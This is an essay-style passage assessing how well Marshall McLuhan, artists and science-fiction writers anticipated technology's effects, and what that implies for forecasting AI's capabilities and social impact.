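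McLuhan's ideas were hard to apply even when they were correct. In 1969 a Miami newspaper editor went through his ideas about the news and found "no generalities here that I am able to distill into editing particulars", according to Nieman Lab's *A newspaper editor’s critique of Marshall McLuhan in 1969* (2011). The editor was judging the ideas, not the newsletter, but subscribers would have had the same difficulty. McLuhan didn't offer them much help, and once said of his work, "I don't pretend to understand it."

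Kitnick explains that people bought it anyway because McLuhan appealed to artists and corporations, who "both craved the next new thing" (quoted in the blog post *Marshall McLuhan*). This fits Schwartz especially well, since he sold to businesses and collected new art. But wanting the next new thing is different from wanting a warning, because an artist or a company can benefit from a novelty that everyone forgets a year later, while a warning is useful only if it is true.

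Some people close to McLuhan disliked the commercial work. Sam Sorbara, a Toronto businessman who admired him, wrote that McLuhan "must not speak to groups such as the one he addressed yesterday" and wondered how much the audience had got out of the talk. Genosko refers to McLuhan's "commercialization at the hands of" Schwartz, but adds that McLuhan was already familiar with promotion. McLuhan seems to have been a willing partner. He recommended the deck to Landers, and in 1966 he had let *Time* use his name in a letter promoting subscriptions, for a fee of one dollar, though he had attacked the magazine and its founder in his first book, *The Mechanical Bride*.

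It's less clear that the money changed what he wrote. The Manuscript Division lists a 1969 manuscript called "The Container Corpse of America", a pun on the Container Corporation, so he was at least willing to make fun of the companies he spoke to. The need to publish on a schedule was probably a bigger problem. DEW Line crews could do their job properly for years without reporting an attack, but Schwartz had promised subscribers something every month.

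McLuhan seems to have filled some of the newsletter with work he was publishing anyway. The essay behind "Breakdown as Breakthrough" had come out in Explorations, a journal that the university's alumni received with their magazine. Alumni could read McLuhan on the subject a month before the executives who paid for the newsletter.

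## How well artists and McLuhan anticipated technology, and what it means for forecasting AI

Judging a warning system means counting its mistakes as well as its successes. A radar can detect an approaching bomber (a hit), fail to detect one (a miss), or report an attack that isn't happening (a false alarm). In October 1960 the new American missile radar in Greenland gave a false alarm because it picked up the rising moon. How early a warning comes also matters, as does whether anyone could have understood it before the event.

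By McLuhan's own account, artists missed television. In the 1966 lecture reproduced in *DEW Line*, he said the revolution it had made in people's senses "came without warning". But two years later, in *Through the Vanishing Point*, he and Parker called Georges Seurat, who painted in dots, the "prophet of TV", to the disbelief of a reviewer in The New York Review of Books. The painting they discussed dates from 1886, more than sixty years before most American homes had a television. Nobody looking at it then could have learned what television would do, so it can't count as a successful prediction. The reviewer wanted McLuhan to "start saying it", meaning to make statements clear enough to prove or disprove.

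### Why remembered successes prove little

Suppose 1,000 new works of art appear in a year, and 10 of them contain a true warning about a technology. A very good critic catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50 works. Only 8 of the critic's roughly 58 warnings, or 14 per cent, are right, so someone who acted on all of them would usually be wrong. Thirty years later, though, people would remember only the 8 correct warnings, and the critic would seem far more reliable than he or she was.

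McLuhan's admirers can choose from the 7,534 quotations in Kuhns's dictionary. Its introduction credits him with describing today's world 70 years ago. As evidence that he addressed AI in 1964, it quotes "The future work of mankind is to achieve relevance", but that line would suit almost any decade. In *Futurist predictions*, a review of well-known futurists, Luu found that poor predictors often promote new forecasts by citing a few old ones that came true or sounded as if they had. McLuhan explained nearly everything by media, and Luu found that people who explained everything by one big idea also tended to predict badly, even if the idea was right.

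### Scoring McLuhan's forecasts

McLuhan's most impressive forecast dates from 1957, when he wrote that nationalism, which he thought print produced, would "eventually splinter the Soviet area" (quoted in McLuhan's New Sciences' *What is the basis of prediction?*, 2020). The Soviet Union broke into fifteen countries along national lines 34 years later, in 1991, although he had set no deadline. His explanation is less secure than the forecast. The Baltic republics led the move to leave, and their having been independent until 1940 explains this at least as well as print does.

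He made a similar forecast about his own country in the 1966 lecture. "Canada is coming to an end", he said, because the railway had held it together and aeroplanes, radio and television were pulling it apart. Sixty years later Canada still has all ten provinces. The strain was real, since Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995. But separatists had been organising since 1960 and some had set off bombs in Montreal in 1963, so newspaper readers already knew about them. McLuhan added the prediction that the country would end, which was a false alarm. He also blamed print for breaking up one country and television for breaking up another, so he would have been able to blame whichever medium was on the rise.

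McLuhan was nearly right about baseball. In *Understanding Media*, in a passage that Kuhns excerpts, he wrote that television had moved the game to "the periphery of American life". By 1968 he called it "doomed". David McDonald, writing for baseballresearch.ca (2023), reports that crowds in the 1960s averaged about 14,000 a game, fewer than in 1946, and that football became the more popular spectator sport in 1972. So the milder claim holds up well. But attendance per game has more than doubled since 1964, and baseball now brings in about $10 billion a year. The leagues changed the rules to help batters, and broadcasters added instant replay, which McLuhan later credited with reviving the game. McDonald seems right that McLuhan misjudged baseball's willingness to adapt.

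McLuhan's forecast about work has had less attention. He expected automation to turn all employment into "paid learning", according to Kuhns, and thought that teachers might become the only group of employees. He meant learning very broadly, and said in 1962 that any child watching television should be paid. He called alarm about unemployment "folly", though he wrote in the same book that finding occupations for people might prove difficult. In 1979 he wrote that "learning a living" would phase out job shortages in the 1980s. But American unemployment reached 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982, then the highest since the Depression, and teachers are still only a few per cent of American workers. He was right that more people would work with information, but employers mostly pay people for what they do with their knowledge, not for acquiring it. The closest thing to paid learning today may be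 the job of grading answers for AI companies, although its purpose is to train the model.

In 1964 McLuhan also wrote that the car would go on reshaping cities "for a decade more", by which time its electronic successors would be obvious. Americans now have about three times as many vehicles as they did then. In the same chapter he quoted a business journalist, William Freeman, who predicted that by the end of the century shoppers would be able to inspect a distant shop's goods on a screen, and that the system would pick up their credit details automatically. Freeman's forecast was more specific than McLuhan's, and it came true on time, with Amazon opening in 1995.

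McLuhan made his largest set of dated forecasts in a 1979 typescript, and Maclean's magazine printed a version of it in January 1980. The table scores six of the forecasts for the coming decade in *Living at the Speed of Light* (McLuhan, 1980).

| Forecast for the 1980s | By 1990 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Representative government will cease | No | No |
| Compulsory education will disappear | No | No |
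| The alphabet will begin to destroy Chinese culture | No | Many people type Chinese with the alphabet but still read characters |
| High-rise offices will become obsolete | No | Many lost tenants after 2020, but companies still use them |
| People will shop and do business from home by computer | Very few did | Yes |
| Privacy will become a "ghost" as people move into data banks | Partly | Largely |

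McLuhan was best at predicting what new equipment would let people do and worst at predicting which institutions would disappear. In the forecasts above, he predicted the end of baseball, the car, Canada, representative government, compulsory schooling, Chinese culture, high-rise offices and the Soviet Union, but only the Soviet Union has ended. Eight forecasts are a small, non-random sample, but the result is awkward for someone whose main subject was how technology changes institutions.

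### Forecasting or close observation

In August 1970 McLuhan told Wolfe on television, "I've always been very careful never to predict anything that had not already happened" (Kuhns gives the date). This describes many of his better forecasts. In another interview that year he said that everybody comes under surveillance and "everybody is put into a data bank", as quoted in *McLuhan on 2017 in 1970* (McLuhan's New Sciences, 2017). Congress had held hearings on a proposed federal data centre four years earlier. In *The lost McLuhan tapes* (Maclean's), he predicted that espionage would become the world's biggest business, and he counted as espionage the audience ratings and consumer surveys that companies were already selling.

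Speaking about books in the 1966 lecture, McLuhan said a person could telephone an information service, explain that they were working on Egyptian arithmetic and knew a little Arabic and French, and get back copied pages chosen to suit them. This is very close to what people now ask of a chatbot. But McLuhan said the service was running "even now in Toronto", so by his own account he was describing something that already existed.

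At other times McLuhan claimed much more, writing in 1959 that "a kind of alchemical foreknowledge" of all a new medium's effects was possible. In 1958 he had said that media study could become a predictive science, but that psychologists had never done the studies it needed, according to *McLuhan on media science in 1958* from McLuhan's New Sciences.

In a 1974 letter to the communications scholar James Carey, McLuhan wrote that in an electric world effects in a sense "precede" their causes, and compared this to saying that "the time was ripe". One of his examples was the bicycle, which had ["paved the way for the automobile"](#). Cyclists did campaign for smooth roads before there were many cars. But smooth roads helped the car to succeed, which doesn't make them an effect of it. If that is all he meant, his claim is sensible and close to Williams's view that people look for a technology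 with purposes already in mind.

It even suggests looking for needs that an invention would meet. But conditions can seem right for an invention before they are. In 1964, when most American homes had both a telephone and a television, AT&T launched a video telephone, the Picturephone, and hardly anyone wanted it.

McLuhan mostly observed the present closely, and he tended to go wrong when he assumed a trend would continue to its end. For example, he concluded that Canada was finished because separatism was growing, and that baseball was dead because it was losing its place. His forecasts would have been better if he had taken his remark to Wolfe more seriously.

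### Tests on novels and novelists

Project Cassandra came closest to testing art as an early warning system, though it looked for warnings of war, not of the effects of technology. Jürgen Wertheimer, a professor of comparative literature at Tübingen, led it with money from the German defence ministry. According to *At first I thought, this is crazy* (Oltermann, 2021), the team began with two past conflicts, in Kosovo and Nigeria, and then looked for new ones. It soon had too many books in too many languages to read. One researcher, Florian Rogge, skimmed no more than 30 novels during the project. Instead of trying to read everything, the team asked writers and critics for help and studied what happened to books after they came out.

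The researchers built a database of 300 books and scored each from −1 to +3 on nine indicators, seven of which concerned censorship, awards, scandals or media response. Boualem Sansal's *2084*, a novel about an Islamist dictatorship, got the highest score, 25 out of 27. Algeria had banned Sansal's books. A ban shows that a government is nervous, but that information comes from the government's reaction as much as from the novel.

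Oltermann reports two successes. The team picked out Algeria about two years before mass protests brought down its president in 2019. Late in 2019, Wertheimer warned that Azerbaijan was sending anti-Armenian books to libraries in Georgia, and a year later Azerbaijan and Armenia were at war. Neither success gave the five to seven years' warning promised for Cassandra, and a defence official said the ministry's data systems could already give about a year's warning.

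The scoring system could not have produced the Algeria forecast, because the researcher who had to turn the team's judgements into numbers joined seven months after the protests began. Armenia and Azerbaijan had been fighting on and off since the late 1980s, so another war was not a bold forecast. Oltermann also gives no count of false alarms, and the calculation in the invented example needs that number. The team describes its aim more modestly on the Project Cassandra website, as showing "potentials" rather than plainly predicting events. The ministry ended the project in 2020, but Wertheimer (2024) was still presenting the method in *Project Cassandra*.

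Arb Research, a forecasting group, counted failures as well as successes when it scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, had chosen the three because they were famous for their stories and not for being right. He describes the design in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and extracted every prediction it could find. Contractors then scored hundreds of them for accuracy and difficulty. Most looked at least 30 years ahead. Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein about 35 per cent.

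This is better evidence than a list of famous correct predictions, but it provides little evidence about art, because Arb deliberately left out the fiction. Arb also didn't compare the writers with a group of engineers or journalists. Whether getting half right is impressive depends on how hard the questions were, which Karnofsky admits is a matter of opinion. He had also argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had some stake in showing that long-range forecasts can work.

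### Artworks about AI

Joy Buolamwini's *Aspire Mirror* is probably one of the better examples of an artist warning about AI. In 2015 Buolamwini, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a mirror that laid images such as a lion's face over the viewer's reflection. The software could not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. The mask worked as an anti-environment because it exposed a flaw that people with pale skin had no reason to notice.

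In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for identifying gender from photographs. The programs were wrong about as many as 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but never more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face-recognition software matched him to the wrong person. Buolamwini's artwork *Aspire Mirror* had exposed a closely related fault about five years before the arrest. But researchers had reported in 2012 that commercial face recognition was less accurate on Black people, so she was not the first to find the problem. She also needed the 2018 tests to show how large it was.

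The artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford released *ImageNet Roulette* in September 2019. People uploaded photographs of themselves and the system labelled them, sometimes with racist or insulting terms. It had been trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that researchers had been using for ten years. ImageNet's creators soon announced that they would remove about 600,000 pictures of people, though they had already been working on the problem. Like *Aspire Mirror*, *ImageNet Roulette* showed people what AI was already doing rather than forecasting what it would do next.

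### Forecasting what AI can do and what it will change

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments, whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on standard tests of mathematics and language. These are poor results, but because the forecasters gave numbers and dates, anyone can check how far off they were and in which direction.

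McLuhan tended to err the other way, by expecting too much of the world to collapse. Both errors can occur with the same technology, which may improve faster than experts expect but change institutions more slowly than prophets expect. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software became good at reading some kinds of scan, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology.

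In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of its effects. McLuhan's predictions about home computers fit this argument. He was right that people would use them to shop, and about thirty years early in expecting high-rise offices to suffer. But past delays may not be a reliable guide if AI begins to do much of the reorganising itself.

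McLuhan asked how media change habits, work and perception, and some people are now asking this about AI. In *McLuhan's Tetrad and Ecomedia Literacy* (2026), Antonio López and McLuhan's grandson Andrew McLuhan examine language models in schools using four questions that McLuhan developed late in life: what a medium enhances, what it makes obsolete, what it brings back, and what it turns into when people push it to an extreme. They think the models help students produce text and get feedback, make routine essays obsolete as a measure of learning, and bring back the old dream of the teaching machine. At the extreme, they think, students hand in competent work without having understood it.

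This shifts attention from the essay, which is obviously better, to the student, who may be worse off. López and McLuhan describe their method as a probe, not a diagnosis, and they don't say when the harm would appear or how large it would be. Someone could turn their last point into a useful forecast by making it specific enough to be proved wrong, for example by predicting that students who start using AI freely this year will write worse without it in 2029 than similar students who did not.

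To check it, researchers would need to know how well students wrote beforehand. In the 1966 lecture, McLuhan said his group wanted to measure people's senses in Greece "before they get television and then afterwards". Greek state television began broadcasting that year. Researchers could study AI in a similar way, recording how long people read, how well they write unaided and whom they ask for advice. They could also ask artists and engineers at the start what they expect to change. They would have to begin where few people use AI yet, and such places are getting harder to find.
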